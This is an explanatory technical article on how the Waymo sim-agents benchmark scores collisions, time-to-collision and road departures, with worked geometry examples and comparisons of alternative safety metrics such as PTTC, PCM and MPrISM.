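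The separating-axis test is a common alternative. Two convex shapes are apart exactly when a straight line fits between them, and for polygons it is enough to try lines parallel to their sides. For two boxes this means at most four directions. For each direction, the program projects both boxes onto an axis perpendicular to the line and checks for a gap between the projections. For the overlapping cars, the lengthways projections run from −2.25 to 2.25 metres and from 1.75 to 6.25 metres, so they overlap by 0.5 metres. The sideways projections overlap by 0.8 metres. Since there is no gap in either direction, the cars overlap, and the depth is the smaller figure, 0.5 metres.

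The test can underestimate the distance between shapes that are apart. For the cars whose nearest points are corners, the shadows have gaps of 1.0 and 0.8 metres, while the true distance is 1.28 metres. A developer who only needs to know whether two vehicles touch can use either method. Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, includes code for both. Waymo also needs the distance, because it uses the distance to the nearest object as a separate measurement.

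### From distance to collision

For agent $i$ at step $t$, the evaluator takes the smallest signed distance to any other agent, and it flags a collision if that distance is ever negative:

$$d_i(t)=\min_{j\ne i}\operatorname{sd}\big(B_i(t),B_j(t)\big),\qquad c_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d_i(t)<0 \text{ for any } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $B_i(t)$ is the agent's box and sd the signed distance. Boxes that touch exactly have a distance of zero and have not collided.

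Waymo's 2024 challenge page instead defines the distance to the nearest object as the smallest distance between the tested vehicle and any other agent, as did the earlier version of the page. Taken literally, this would leave out the distance between two other simulated cars that scrape past each other. Montali and colleagues measure each agent's distance to the nearest object in the scene. Theirs is probably the right reading, because Waymo also sets the collision flag when an object hits any other object, which requires distances between all the agents.

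"Any other agent" excludes road users who arrive after the first second, because the evaluator removes them from the recording too. If the recorded car spent most of the scene 3 metres behind a van that entered from a side street, its recorded distance is measured to some other vehicle, perhaps 30 metres away. Simulated cars can also drive through the space the van occupied without penalty.

The collision flag catches gross failures. The random agent, one of the baselines in the 2023 results, places all road users close to a single point near the tested vehicle, so they overlap, and its collision score is 0.000. Flagging smaller overlaps as collisions is harder to justify.

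An overlap of a few centimetres counts as a collision just as a deep one does. If two people walk arm in arm with their centres 0.6 metres apart, and each has a box 0.8 metres wide, their signed distance is −0.2 metres and both count as colliding for as long as they walk. Errors in box size can also create false collisions, because the sizes stay fixed during a rollout. If the tracking software made a car 30 centimetres too long at the last step of the history, its box extends 15 centimetres too far at each end throughout, and would overlap the box of a car stopped 10 centimetres away in a queue. False contacts also occur in the recorded drives, and Emerge Lab's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark* offers a selection of 229 scenes without collisions caused by labelling mistakes.

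Some information about the depth of an overlap is kept, because the distance to the nearest object is also scored, and −0.02 and −1.5 metres are different distances. How much this helps depends on whether the two values fall into different histogram bins. The evaluator could also set a tolerance and ignore overlaps of less than, say, 10 centimetres, but it would then miss some real scrapes, and even a light touch between a car and a cyclist can be serious.

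The collision flag does not depend on speed or fault. A bump at walking pace has the same value as a side impact at 50 km/h, and a car hit from behind gets the same flag as the car that hit it. If one simulated car hits five parked cars, all six agents are counted as having collided. Cornelisse adds that one brief contact and several collisions can receive the same score. Some other benchmarks count only the collisions that an agent caused.

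The lack of a fault rule also matters when entrants filter collisions out of their rollouts. The 2023 entry Collision Avoidance Detour (CAD) sampled a new future whenever it predicted a collision. Montali and colleagues warn that such filtering can remove crashes the tested vehicle caused, which makes its driving software look safer than it is.

### Bridges, and the time between steps

Entrants upload the vertical position of every agent, but a box polygon is a flat outline. If the calculation uses only these outlines, as the paper's description suggests, a car on a flyover counts as colliding with any car directly below it. In March 2024 Waymo announced better off-road detection at overpasses but mentioned no such change for collisions.

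The false contacts only partly cancel out when simulations are compared with recordings, even though both go through the same calculation. Whether one car is directly above another at a given moment depends on a second or two of timing, which even a perfectly realistic simulator will not reproduce in every rollout. The false contacts therefore add noise in scenes with bridges, which are a small minority.

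The evaluator also misses any contact that begins and ends between two steps, because it has positions only for every tenth of a second. For two cars to pass through each other head-on undetected, they would have to move 9 metres, their combined length, relative to each other in a single step, which takes a closing speed of 90 m/s (324 km/h). A car and a pedestrian with a box 0.8 metres deep would need 53 m/s (191 km/h). Nobody drives that fast in a town, and a simulated agent that jumped that far would have an implausible recorded speed.

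Checking for collisions only at each time step can miss a clipped corner. Suppose two cars cross at a right angle, each at 15 m/s (54 km/h). At one step, the first car's front bumper has just reached the second car's side, and the last 1.5 metres of the second car are still in the first car's path. A step later (0.1 seconds), the first car has moved forward 1.5 metres and the second car's tail has just cleared it. The signed distance is zero at both steps, so no collision is counted. But halfway between them the cars overlapped by 0.75 metres in each direction, which on a real street would be a serious crash.

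That is the worst case at this speed, and it happens only with unlucky timing. A clip half as deep goes undetected about half the time, depending on where the steps fall. Either way, the simulated cars continue undamaged, because the benchmark doesn't simulate the physics of impact. Games have the same problem with fast objects, and physics engines deal with it by checking the motion between steps as well as the positions at each step. Catto notes that Box2D, an open-source engine, uses GJK for this. Waymo could do the same with the positions it already has, but it would take more computation.

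### Square corners and rounded ones

Until March 2024 the evaluator treated every road user as a rectangle, which fits poorly at the corners. Transoft Solutions' *Corners*, a help page for software that simulates turning vehicles, warns that rectangular outlines can add too much safety margin compared with a realistic bumper radius.

If a car's corner is an arc of radius $r$, the corner of the rectangle around it is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the arc's centre, so it extends $(\sqrt{2}-1)\,r$ beyond the rounded corner. For a 2-metre-wide car, $r$ is at most 1 metre, which makes each end a semicircle and gives an error of about 0.41 metres at each corner. When two cars pass corner to corner, the error can double.

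Waymo's 2024 update replaced the rectangles with capsules, which have straight sides and semicircular ends. To find the distance between two capsules, a program shrinks each box on every side by the radius of its rounded ends, computes the signed distance between the smaller boxes as before, and subtracts both radii. For a 4.5 by 2 metre car with fully rounded ends, the smaller box is a line 2.5 metres long.

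The table gives the signed distance between two parallel cars of this size for square corners, corners with a radius of 0.3 metres, and full capsules.

| Position of the second car | Square corners | 0.3 m radius | Capsule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 m ahead, 1.2 m to the left | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 1.23 m |
| 4.4 m ahead, 1.9 m to the left | −0.10 m | 0.11 m | 0.69 m |
| 4.1 m ahead, 1.2 m to the left | −0.40 m | −0.40 m | 0.00 m |
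| 4.0 m ahead, 1.2 m to the left | −0.50 m | −0.50 m | −0.08 m |

The second row is the false contact that the change was meant to remove. The rectangles overlap by 10 centimetres at one corner, but cars with even slightly rounded bumpers would miss each other. The third row shows the drawback of the change. One car has run 40 centimetres into the back of another, with 0.8 metres of their widths in line, but the two capsules only just touch. The evaluator does not count a distance of zero as a collision, so it would record none, although most real cars have fairly flat bumpers and would have hit each other.

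Rounding the corners distorts flat-fronted vehicles most. A fully rounded bus 2.5 metres wide loses 0.52 metres at each corner, and a turning bus might well hit a cyclist with its front corner.

Waymo's announcement says that capsules approximate real shapes better than square boxes, and the 2025 challenge page repeats this. For corner-to-corner passes it is clearly true. Judging by the middle column, a moderate radius would remove many of the false contacts and keep nearly all of the real ones. The announcement does not state the radius, so the evaluator's corners may be less round than "capsule" implies. If so, its distances lie between those in the last two columns.

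### Three sets of collision scores

Waymo had already corrected the collision code once, in December 2023. According to its *Sim Agents (v0)* page, which holds the results from before 5 December that year, the new version (V1) improved the accuracy of the collision and off-road calculations. That page doesn't describe the error, and neither do Montali and colleagues in their paper, who say only that the correction raised most entries' collision, off-road and combined scores.

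The final results of the 2023 competition were computed with the uncorrected code, whereas the paper gives corrected figures, so the winner's collision score of 0.893 in the paper is not the one that decided the prize. The change to capsules came in March 2024, and Waymo did not rescore the older entries. Collision scores therefore come from three versions: the original 2023 code, the corrected code and the capsule version. If a 2024 entry has a higher collision score than a 2023 one, the difference may reflect both better driving and the rounder vehicle shape, and the published scores do not show how much each contributed.

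## What does time-to-collision measure, and where does it mislead?

Time-to-collision (TTC), the remaining interaction measurement, combines distance with speed. It is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present velocities. The collision flag misses most dangerous moments in traffic because they end without contact. Two simulators can have the same crash rate even if drivers in one brake early for a stationary queue and drivers in the other brake at the last moment. Distance to the nearest road user is also insufficient because it ignores speed. A gap of 10 metres is normal in slow traffic, but a driver doing 50 km/h who is 10 metres from a stationary car can no longer stop in time.

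### From near misses to a formula

*Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger* (Hayward, 1972) proposed time-to-collision to the US Highway Research Board as an objective way to detect near misses. Time-to-collision is the time left until the two vehicles in an unsafe event collide.

Criticality Metrics' *Time To Collision (TTC)*, an entry in an online catalogue of danger measures, gives a general definition for two road users at time $t$:

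$$\mathrm{TTC}(t)=\min\big(\{\tau\ge 0 : d(p_1(t+\tau),\,p_2(t+\tau))=0\}\cup\{\infty\}\big).$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predicted positions and $d$ is the distance between the two road users. TTC is the time until that distance first reaches zero, or infinity if it never does. The definition doesn't specify how to predict the positions. The usual assumption is that both road users keep their present speed and direction, and it causes most of the problems with TTC.

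Suppose a car drives east at 10 m/s. A second car, 30 metres ahead of it and 28 metres to its right, drives north at 10 m/s. Both are 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide. After $t$ seconds the second car's centre is $30-10t$ metres ahead of the first car's and $28-10t$ metres to the right. Because the cars are at right angles, they overlap in either direction when their centres are less than 3.25 metres apart in that direction (half of one car's length plus half of the other's width). They overlap sideways after 2.475 seconds and lengthways after 2.675 seconds. They touch once they overlap in both directions, so TTC is about 2.7 seconds.

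When one car follows another in a lane, only the distance along the lane matters, and the definition becomes a fraction:

$$\mathrm{TTC}=\frac{x_{\text{lead}}-x_{\text{follow}}-\ell}{v_{\text{follow}}-v_{\text{lead}}},$$

where $x$ is the position of each car's centre along the lane, $v$ its speed and $\ell$ the length of a car. The top line is the gap between the bumpers and the bottom line is the closing speed. A 20-metre gap closing at 5 m/s gives a TTC of 4 seconds. If the follower is no faster than the leader, TTC is infinite.

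### One name, several formulas

People use the name time-to-collision (TTC) for calculations that give different results when the cars are not in line. ASAM, an association that publishes standards for testing and simulating vehicles, defines TTC in two ways in OpenSCENARIO, its standard for describing traffic situations to a simulator. Version 1.x divides the distance by the relative speed, while version 2.0 uses the time left until a possible collision if both road users keep their current velocities. *TimeToCollision*, a note on ASAM's development site, compares the two and suggests either agreeing on one definition or explaining the difference in the migration guide.

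The two definitions can give very different answers. If two cars approach each other in neighbouring lanes, 60 metres apart and each doing 15 m/s, dividing distance by relative speed gives a TTC of 2 seconds. But the cars will pass with more than a metre between their sides, so under version 2.0 their TTC is infinite. In ASAM's *TimeToCollisionCondition*, a user of version 1.x asks how to handle a similar problem with lane changes. When one car moves into the other's lane, the sideways distance between them shrinks, so a program can compute a time from it even though no collision will happen.

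Ansys, a simulation software company, has a calculator that finds the nearest vehicle that might collide with the tested one. It computes time-to-collision from the distance between the two vehicles and the difference between their speeds. If the other vehicle is faster, the calculator returns the largest value it can store. Two cars meeting head-on in the same lane, each travelling at 15 m/s, have a speed difference of zero, so this method predicts no collision however close they are.

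### The version in the Waymo benchmark

Montali and colleagues define TTC as the time before an agent collides with the object it is following, if there is one, assuming constant speeds. The evaluator repeats the calculation for each agent at every step:

1. Look ahead of the agent for objects that it could be following. An object qualifies if its heading is close enough to the agent's and its sideways offset is small enough.
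2. Take the nearest of these as the leader and measure the gap to it.
3. Subtract the leader's speed from the agent's speed. If the result is positive, divide the gap by it.
4. Cut any result above 5 seconds down to 5 seconds. An agent that has no leader, or is not catching up with its leader, also gets 5 seconds.

Montali and colleagues don't give numbers for the heading and offset conditions. The 5-second cap comes from Waymo's evaluation code, and some cap is necessary because a histogram can't represent infinite values.

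The cap loses little information about danger. To avoid hitting a leader that keeps a constant speed, a follower must brake at no less than

$$b=\frac{(\text{closing speed})^2}{2\times\text{gap}}=\frac{\text{closing speed}}{2\times\mathrm{TTC}}.$$

At a TTC of 5 seconds, even a driver closing at 20 m/s needs only 2 m/s², which is moderate braking.

The table applies four methods to the situations described so far. "None" means that the formula predicts no collision.

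| Situation | Distance ÷ relative speed | First contact at present velocities | Distance ÷ difference in speeds | Waymo benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following, 20 m gap, closing at 5 m/s | 4.0 s | 4.0 s | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Crossing at right angles, 10 m/s each | 2.6 s | 2.7 s | none | 5.0 s |
| Oncoming in the same lane, 60 m gap, 15 m/s each | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | none | 5.0 s |
| Oncoming in the next lane, same speeds and gap | 2.0 s | infinite | none | 5.0 s |

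In the second and third rows the cars are less than three seconds from a crash, but the Waymo method gives them the same value as cars on an empty road. Two cars merging into one lane from opposite sides also count as having no leader until they are nearly in line. The collision flag records any crash that results from these conflicts, and the distance to the nearest object records how close the cars came, but TTC adds no information about the approach.

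Reversing vehicles cause another error. A lorry backing at 2 m/s towards a car waiting 6 metres behind it will hit the car in 3 seconds. The benchmark's speeds have no sign, so if the TTC calculation uses them, the lorry appears to be pulling away and the waiting car is assigned a TTC of 5 seconds.

### Vehicles only, since 2025

Waymo's 2023 challenge page defined TTC for agents in general, but in 2025 Waymo added a filter that restricts it to vehicles. The announcement gives no reason. A plausible one is that TTC works less well for pedestrians and cyclists. Criticality Metrics rates it as optimal for road vehicles and sub-optimal for vulnerable road users, which include both groups. For example, a pedestrian half a metre behind another and walking 0.25 m/s faster has a TTC of 2 seconds, but can easily step around the person in front. The filter removes thousands of these meaningless values,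 but it also removes real collision risks, such as a cyclist about to ride into the back of a stopped car.

Software that recomputes the score can easily apply TTC to the wrong agents. In January 2026 Cornelisse found that PufferDrive was computing TTC for all agents, while Waymo's evaluator used only vehicles. The corrected version filters by the type of the agent being scored, so a car that follows a cyclist still counts. Cornelisse also went back to the 2024 weights, which leave out red-light running, because PufferDrive cannot measure it. The resulting score combines the 2024 weights with the 2025 filter.

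### When the leader brakes

The 4-second figure for a 20-metre gap closing at 5 m/s holds only if the leader keeps its speed. Suppose the leader is doing 10 m/s and the follower 15 m/s when the leader starts to brake at 4 m/s². The gap after $t$ seconds is

$$20-5t-2t^2,$$

which reaches zero at $t=(-5+\sqrt{185})/4\approx 2.15$ seconds. The follower has little more than half the time that TTC suggested. The crash would also be much harder, because the closing speed has risen from 5 to 13.6 m/s by the time the cars touch.

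Two cars travelling 2 metres apart at 30 m/s have an infinite TTC, because the gap isn't closing. If the front car brakes at 4 m/s², the car behind hits it after one second unless its driver reacts. By TTC, this is safer than the 20-metre gap, but a crash happens in less than half the time if the front car brakes.

Engineers often deal with this by adding time headway, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. Foretellix's *Introduction to Safety Metrics*, documentation from a company that makes testing software for automated driving, measures headway from front bumper to front bumper. For two 4.5-metre cars with a 2-metre gap at 30 m/s, that gives 6.5 / 30 ≈ 0.22 seconds. The Waymo benchmark does not measure headway, but this kind of tailgating would still change an agent's distance to the nearest object, unless a car in the next lane was closer.

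### Noise, lane changes and bends

A small error in speed can change TTC a lot when the gap is closing slowly. Suppose the measured closing speed is off by up to 0.2 m/s in either direction, which can happen even with smoothed tracks because each car's speed has its own error. A 20-metre gap closing at 5 m/s has a true TTC of 4 seconds, and the measured value will be between 3.8 and 4.2 seconds. A 2-metre gap closing at 0.5 m/s also has a true TTC of 4 seconds, but the measured value can be anywhere from 2.9 seconds to the cap. Slow approaches like this are common in queues, where they are harmless.

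TTC can also jump because of how the leader is chosen. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which compares danger measures, treats a vehicle as the leader if its sideways offset is less than 2 metres. Suppose a car doing 20 m/s comes up behind one doing 15 m/s in the next lane, and the slower car moves across at 1 m/s. If the lanes are 4 metres wide, the slower car takes two seconds to come within 2 metres of the faster car's line. Until then the faster car has no leader, and the Waymo cap would put its TTC at 5 seconds. If the gap is 10 metres at that point, TTC drops to 2 seconds in a single step, although the danger has been growing since the lane change began.

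On a bend, the rule can select the wrong car. Suppose a road curves left with a radius of 100 metres. A car 30 metres further along the follower's lane is about 4.5 metres to the left of the follower's straight-ahead line. A car beside it, one 4-metre lane to the right, is only 0.6 metres from that line, so a 2-metre rule would select the car in the wrong lane. Comparing headings doesn't help, because both cars have turned by the same 17 degrees. Yan and colleagues used a straight road, where this problem doesn't arise. Montali and colleagues mention heading and lateral distance but not lanes, so the Waymo evaluator may have the same problem.

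TTC also ignores any steering the driver is about to do. A driver who closes on a slow lorry at 10 m/s and pulls out to overtake when 15 metres away reaches a TTC of 1.5 seconds. That is dangerous by some of the thresholds listed in Criticality Metrics, which range from 1 to 3 seconds, but the driver may have planned the manoeuvre well in advance. Even so, Criticality Metrics rates the measure's specificity as high, because few harmless situations have a predicted collision, and its sensitivity as only medium, because a critical scene may have none. It also warns that TTC loses much of its validity at intersections.

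TTC also doesn't reflect how severe a crash would be. A car 2 metres from another and closing at 1 m/s has a TTC of 2 seconds, and so does a car 40 metres away and closing at 20 m/s. The first car needs to brake at only 0.25 m/s² to avoid a crash, and would do little damage if it didn't brake. The second must brake hard, at 5 m/s², and its impact would have 400 times the energy for the same masses. Criticality Metrics mentions a variant that multiplies a modified TTC by an estimate of severity based on speed.

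### Allowing for acceleration and turning

Researchers have proposed many replacements for TTC, and each one drops or softens a particular assumption. The simplest replacements drop the assumption of constant speed. Criticality Metrics' *PTTC (Potential Time To Collision)* describes a version in which the follower keeps its speed and the leader brakes at a constant rate. With $c$ for the closing speed, $g$ for the gap and $b$ for the leader's braking rate, it amounts to

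$$\mathrm{PTTC}=\frac{-c+\sqrt{c^2+2bg}}{b}.$$

For the 20-metre gap, this gives the 2.15 seconds found above. The catalogue writes the closing speed as $\dot d$, which many readers would take to mean the rate at which the distance changes. That rate is −5 m/s here, and putting it into the formula gives 4.65 seconds, which is longer than the TTC with no braking.

Modified TTC uses the accelerations of both vehicles, so $b$ becomes the difference between them. *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues) lists Modified TTC and Worst TTC as attempts to capture how both vehicles speed up and slow down.

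Formulas of this kind treat a braking car as if it would go into reverse after stopping. If the gap in the example were 60 metres, the formula would give 4.4 seconds, but the real figure is 4.8 seconds because the leader stops after 2.5 seconds. Measurement noise is a bigger problem. If two cars are 2 metres apart at the same speed and the measured acceleration of one is wrong by 0.5 m/s², modified TTC can fall from infinity to 2.8 seconds. Smoothed tracks can easily contain an error of that size.

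In *Second-Order Time to Collision With Non-Static Acceleration*, Nick Zinat Matin, Yeo and colleagues (2025) also allow for turning. They assume that each driver holds the steering wheel at a fixed angle and keeps constant pressure on the pedal, which matches the bicycle model. They say earlier methods that used acceleration considered only acceleration along the direction of travel. The fixed steering angle would help on a steady bend, where it predicts that a car will follow the road rather than go straight off it. It would help less at the start of a turn, when the steering angle is still changing.

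### Collisions from any direction

Two-dimensional versions of TTC still assume constant velocities but do not require one car to follow another. According to Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *An improved 2D time-to-collision for articulated vehicles*, ordinary TTC estimates the time to a rear-end collision, and an earlier two-dimensional version extended it to sideswipes. That version assumed that both vehicles have the same heading, so it does not suit a lorry whose trailer points in a different direction from its cab. Behera and colleagues therefore developed a version for articulated vehicles.

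Jiao (2022), in *TwoDimTTC.py*, provides a short program that handles two boxes at any angle. It needs the position, velocity, heading, length and width of each vehicle, and it works as follows:

1. Find the four corners of each box.
2. From each corner of the first box, draw a line in the direction of the first vehicle's velocity relative to the second.
3. Find where these lines cross the sides of the second box, and take the shortest distance from a corner to a crossing point.
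4. Divide that distance by the relative speed.
5. Swap the two vehicles, repeat, and keep the smaller result.

Time-to-collision is infinite if the vehicles are moving apart or the lines miss. If the boxes already overlap, the program usually returns a negative number. Jiao warns that a slight overlap can produce a tiny positive time instead, and supplies a separate distance function to catch such cases.

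For the two cars crossing at right angles, the program gives the correct 2.7 seconds. It also distinguishes an oncoming car in the same lane from one in the next lane. Waymo's evaluator already receives the necessary inputs (each agent's box, heading and positions), but the method would produce many false alarms at junctions and on bends. A car waiting to turn is often in the straight-line path of a car that is about to steer past it. Waymo's narrower rule avoids most of these because it considers only vehicles that are roughly in line.

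### How long danger lasts, and whether the driver can escape

A single low TTC value doesn't measure how long a dangerous situation lasted. Minderhoud and Bovy proposed two measures that account for duration. Time exposed TTC is the total time during which TTC is below a threshold. Time integrated TTC also accounts for how far below the threshold it is. Suppose the threshold is 3 seconds, and one driver's TTC dips to 1.9 seconds for a tenth of a second while another's stays at 2 seconds for three seconds. The first driver has the lower minimum, but the second driver's exposure is 30 times as long and the integrated value about 27 times as large. Both measures still assume constant velocity because they are calculated from ordinary TTC values.

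Some methods calculate whether a driver could still avoid a collision. The PEGASUS Criticality Metric (PCM), from a German research project on testing automated vehicles, computes the tested vehicle's best evasive action over the next two seconds, assuming that other vehicles keep their speed and heading. The planned action balances the distances to other vehicles against how hard the tested vehicle must brake or steer. PCM uses the largest acceleration in that plan as its measure of danger.

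The Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric (MPrISM), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, drops the assumption that other drivers are predictable. It assumes that one nearby vehicle does the worst thing physically possible while the tested vehicle makes the best response. For each tenth of a second up to one second ahead, a program solves

$$\min_{u_{\text{other}}}\;\max_{u_{\text{tested}}}\;\lVert x_{\text{other}}-x_{\text{tested}}\rVert,$$

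where each $u$ is a sequence of braking and steering actions within the limits of tyre grip, and each $x$ is a position at the end of the sequence. If the resulting distance is below 4 metres, the program counts a collision at that time. It repeats this for every nearby vehicle and keeps the shortest time.

### A comparison on 5,050 simulated trips

Yan and colleagues compared TTC, PCM and MPrISM by checking whether each would have raised an alarm before a crash became unavoidable. They had complete recordings, so they knew where every vehicle went. At each moment of a trip, an optimisation program searched for any path that would keep the tested vehicle clear of the others' recorded movements for the next two seconds. If there was no such path, the crash was unavoidable. On a trip without a crash, every alarm counted as false.

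The researchers generated 5,050 trips of 400 metres each on a straight three-lane motorway in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, and 50 of the trips ended in a crash. They report that 48.5% of crashes were rear-end, 32.28% were at an angle and 19.22% were sideswipes, in line with US crash statistics. These percentages are perhaps weighted, because in a plain count of 50 crashes each would be 2%. They tried 40 alarm thresholds between 0.1 and 4 seconds for TTC and MPrISM, and ten between 0.8 and 8 m/s² for PCM.

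MPrISM had the highest recall, meaning it caught the largest share of the moments that needed an alarm. But its precision, the share of alarms that were justified, was generally lower than that of PCM and TTC. PCM had higher recall than TTC at about the same precision. MPrISM also had the largest area under the ROC curve, a standard summary of performance over all thresholds, and TTC had the smallest. This ranking stayed the same when the researchers required alarms half a second or a full second earlier, although all three metrics did worse.

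Two crashes show why TTC came last. In one, a car cut in front of the tested vehicle. TTC gave no warning when the crash became unavoidable, because the other car was still in its own lane and did not count as the leader. In the other, both vehicles moved into the same lane, and TTC failed again, partly because the car in front was faster. PCM missed both crashes. In the cut-in, it predicted that the tested vehicle could escape into the next lane, but the other car moved across more sharply than the constant-velocity assumption allowed.

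MPrISM detected the cut-in, but it also raised a false alarm during ordinary overtaking, partly because it assumes a worst-case driver who would steer into the tested vehicle. Its crude collision rule also contributed. The rule counts two cars as colliding when their centres are 4 metres apart or less, and the simulated lanes are 4 metres wide, so cars side by side in the middle of their lanes already meet it. The same rule made MPrISM miss the crash in which both vehicles changed lanes, because cars 5 metres long can touch while their centres are more than 4 metres apart.

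The team also analysed a real crash at a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where a car entering the roundabout failed to give way. MPrISM raised an alarm 0.7 seconds before the crash became unavoidable and PCM 0.5 seconds before. TTC failed because the entering car never counted as the leader.

This is good evidence that the car-following form of TTC misses many crashes, but it doesn't settle how the three measures rank in general. Fifty simulated crashes on a straight road are a small sample, and none of the trips included junctions, where TTC ought to do worst. Counting every alarm on a crash-free trip as false also penalises a measure for detecting a genuine near miss. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this, but left near misses out because they are hard to define objectively. They recommend prioritising recall for a system that must intervene in time and precision for judging a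 vehicle's record on the road.

Yan and colleagues computed TTC only for the tested vehicle, so it could not detect a car approaching from behind. This failure matters less in the Waymo benchmark, which computes TTC for every vehicle it scores, so the approach would appear in the TTC of the car behind.

### Why a poor alarm can still help to compare traffic

Waymo uses TTC to compare the recorded drive with the rollouts, not to predict crashes. If a simulator reproduced real driving exactly, both sets of TTC values would have the same distribution even if the formula were a poor guide to danger, because its errors would be the same in both. For example, an overtaking driver gets a low TTC in the recording, and a simulated driver who overtakes the same way gets one too. A difference between the distributions is therefore evidence of a difference in driving.

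Suppose a recorded car closes on a leader for 8 of its 80 steps, with a TTC of about 3 seconds, and spends the other 72 at the cap. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only two histogram bins, one for values below 5 seconds and one for the cap. The score is the exponential of the average log-likelihood. A simulator whose cars are below the cap 10% of the time, like the recorded car, scores

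$$\exp(0.1\ln 0.1+0.9\ln 0.9)\approx 0.72.$$

A simulator with cautious cars, whose TTC is below the cap only 1% of the time, scores 0.63, and one with aggressive cars, whose TTC is below it 30% of the time, scores 0.64. Both lose points, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether a TTC of 3 seconds leads to a crash.

A simulator can match the recorded TTC distribution without driving well, because most vehicles are at the cap most of the time. In the 2023 results, even the random agent scored 0.734 on TTC, compared with 0.881 for a copy of the recorded drives. TTC can also miss differences in how vehicles drive. A simulated driver who cuts across a junction just ahead of oncoming traffic and one who waits for a safe gap can both have a TTC of 5 seconds throughout.

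The formula's errors also cancel only if the recorded and simulated tracks are equally noisy. As with acceleration, tracking noise scatters the recorded values, especially in slow queues, so a simulated car can score lower because it moves smoothly.

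## How is leaving the road detected?

Map metrics detect faults that interaction metrics mostly miss, such as a simulated car driving across an empty pavement into a building. *Evaluating Traffic and Scenario Generation using Fidelity and Diversity Metrics*, a master's thesis from the University of Tübingen (Fauth, 2025), lists the weights used in the 2025 score. The road-departure (off-road) flag has a weight of 0.25, the same as collisions, while the distance to the road edge and the red-light flag have 0.05 each.

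### Lines with a road side

Each scene's map stores a road edge as a polyline, a chain of three-dimensional points joined by straight segments. In one of the formats Waymo publishes, the points are 1 metre apart, so on a bend with a radius of 10 metres the segments stay within about a centimetre of the true curve.

The order of the points shows which side the road is on, because the road is always on the left when following the chain from the first point to the last. The outer boundary of a paved area therefore runs anticlockwise, and the edge of a traffic island runs clockwise. If a line's points are stored in reverse order, every result near it will have the wrong sign.

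Montali and colleagues measure the signed distance from an agent to the nearest road edge, which in Waymo's convention is negative on the road and positive off it. Other researchers reverse the signs. *Data-driven Diffusion Models for Enhancing Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Traffic Simulations* (2024), for instance, measures from the vehicle's centre and makes the distance positive on the road.

### One corner and one segment

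The details below follow the developer gzzyyxy's translation of Waymo's map code into PyTorch, a machine-learning library, posted as *longsim-base / backups /dev /metrics /map_features.py*. The translation may differ from the code Waymo runs today.

For a point $P$ and an edge segment from $A$ to $B$, the code first finds how far along the segment the nearest point lies, as a fraction $t$ of its length:

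$$t=\frac{(P-A)\cdot(B-A)}{\lVert B-A\rVert^2}.$$

A value below 0 or above 1 means that the nearest point is an end of the segment, so the code limits $t$ to that range and gets the nearest point $Q=A+t(B-A)$. The side comes from the cross product

$$c=(x_P-x_A)(y_B-y_A)-(y_P-y_A)(x_B-x_A),$$

which is negative when $P$ is to the left of the segment and positive when it is to the right. The signed distance is the length of $P-Q$ with the sign of $c$.

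Take a segment from $A=(0,0)$ to $B=(4,3)$, in metres, and the front right corner of a car at $P=(3,1)$. The segment is 5 metres long, so $t=(3\times4+1\times3)/25=0.6$ and the closest point on the segment to $P$ is $Q=(2.4,1.8)$. The distance from $P$ to $Q$ is $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.8^2}=1.0$ metre. The cross product is $3\times3-1\times4=5$, which is positive, so this corner is 1 metre off the road.

If the car is 2 metres wide and parallel to the edge, its front left corner is at (1.8, 2.6). The nearest point on the segment is the same, but the cross product is −5, so that corner is 1 metre inside the road. The code calculates a distance for each of the four bottom corners of the box and keeps the largest, which here is +1.0 metre, for the corner furthest off the road. It flags the car as off-road if this value is above zero at any step of the simulation, so clipping the kerb with one corner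 for a tenth of a second counts the same as crossing a field for eight seconds.

The distance itself is scored at every step, but in histogram bins 6 metres wide, so small crossings register mainly through the flag.

### Which part of the vehicle counts

Testing the corners is stricter than testing the centre, because a car 90 centimetres over the kerb would still have its centre on the road. In the example, the centre of the car lies exactly on the edge line. Zhang and colleagues test the centre against a map of the drivable area and leave out agents that are already off the road. Emerge Lab's simulator counts a departure when the vehicle intersects an edge line. The three methods disagree in some ordinary cases.

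| Situation | Corners (Waymo) | Centre point | Crossing an edge line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right side of the car 0.5 m over the kerb | off-road | on the road | off-road |
| Car drives over a 1 m wide island, which passes between its wheels | on the road | off-road | off-road |
| Car stands in a car park, clear of the edge line | off-road | off-road | on the road |

In the second row, each corner passes half a metre to the side of the island, so none of them is ever over it.

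Waymo's corner test also uses the square corners of each vehicle's box, although its collision test has treated vehicles as capsules with rounded ends since March 2024. If a car's bumper has a corner radius of 0.3 metres, its bodywork lies 12 centimetres inside each corner of the box, so a tight turn can count as a departure even if the car never reaches the kerb. A turning bus can also count as off the road when its front swings out over the pavement, even if all its wheels stay on the road.

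With an area threshold, most of these cases would not count as departures. CARLA's *Driving Benchmark Performance Metrics*, documentation for an open-source driving simulator, counts a departure only if more than a set area of the vehicle is outside the road.

### Where segments meet, and where lines stop

When the nearest point on an edge is a joint between two segments, a car's corner can be on the road side of one segment's line and the off-road side of the other's. For example, a slip road may leave a main road at a shallow angle, with a wedge of grass between them. The edge runs 10 metres along one side of the wedge, from (0, 0) to its tip at (10, 0), then turns sharply right and goes back along the other side to (0, −1). A car's corner at (10.5, −0.2) is on tarmac just beyond the tip. It is to the right of the first segment's line, so using that segment alone would put it 0.54 metres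 off the road. It is to the left of the second segment's line, which gives the correct signed distance of −0.54 metres.

The code handles this by checking which way the edge turns. At a right turn, as here, a point is on the road if it is to the left of at least one of the two segments. At a left turn, it must be to the left of both.

A closed line, such as the edge of a traffic island, also needs this rule where its last segment meets its first. The code treats a line as closed if its ends are less than a metre apart. But it pads all the lines in a scene with blank entries to the length of the longest, and for a shorter closed line it looks for the neighbouring segment among the blanks, then falls back on a single segment. This matters only if the line starts and ends at a sharp corner.

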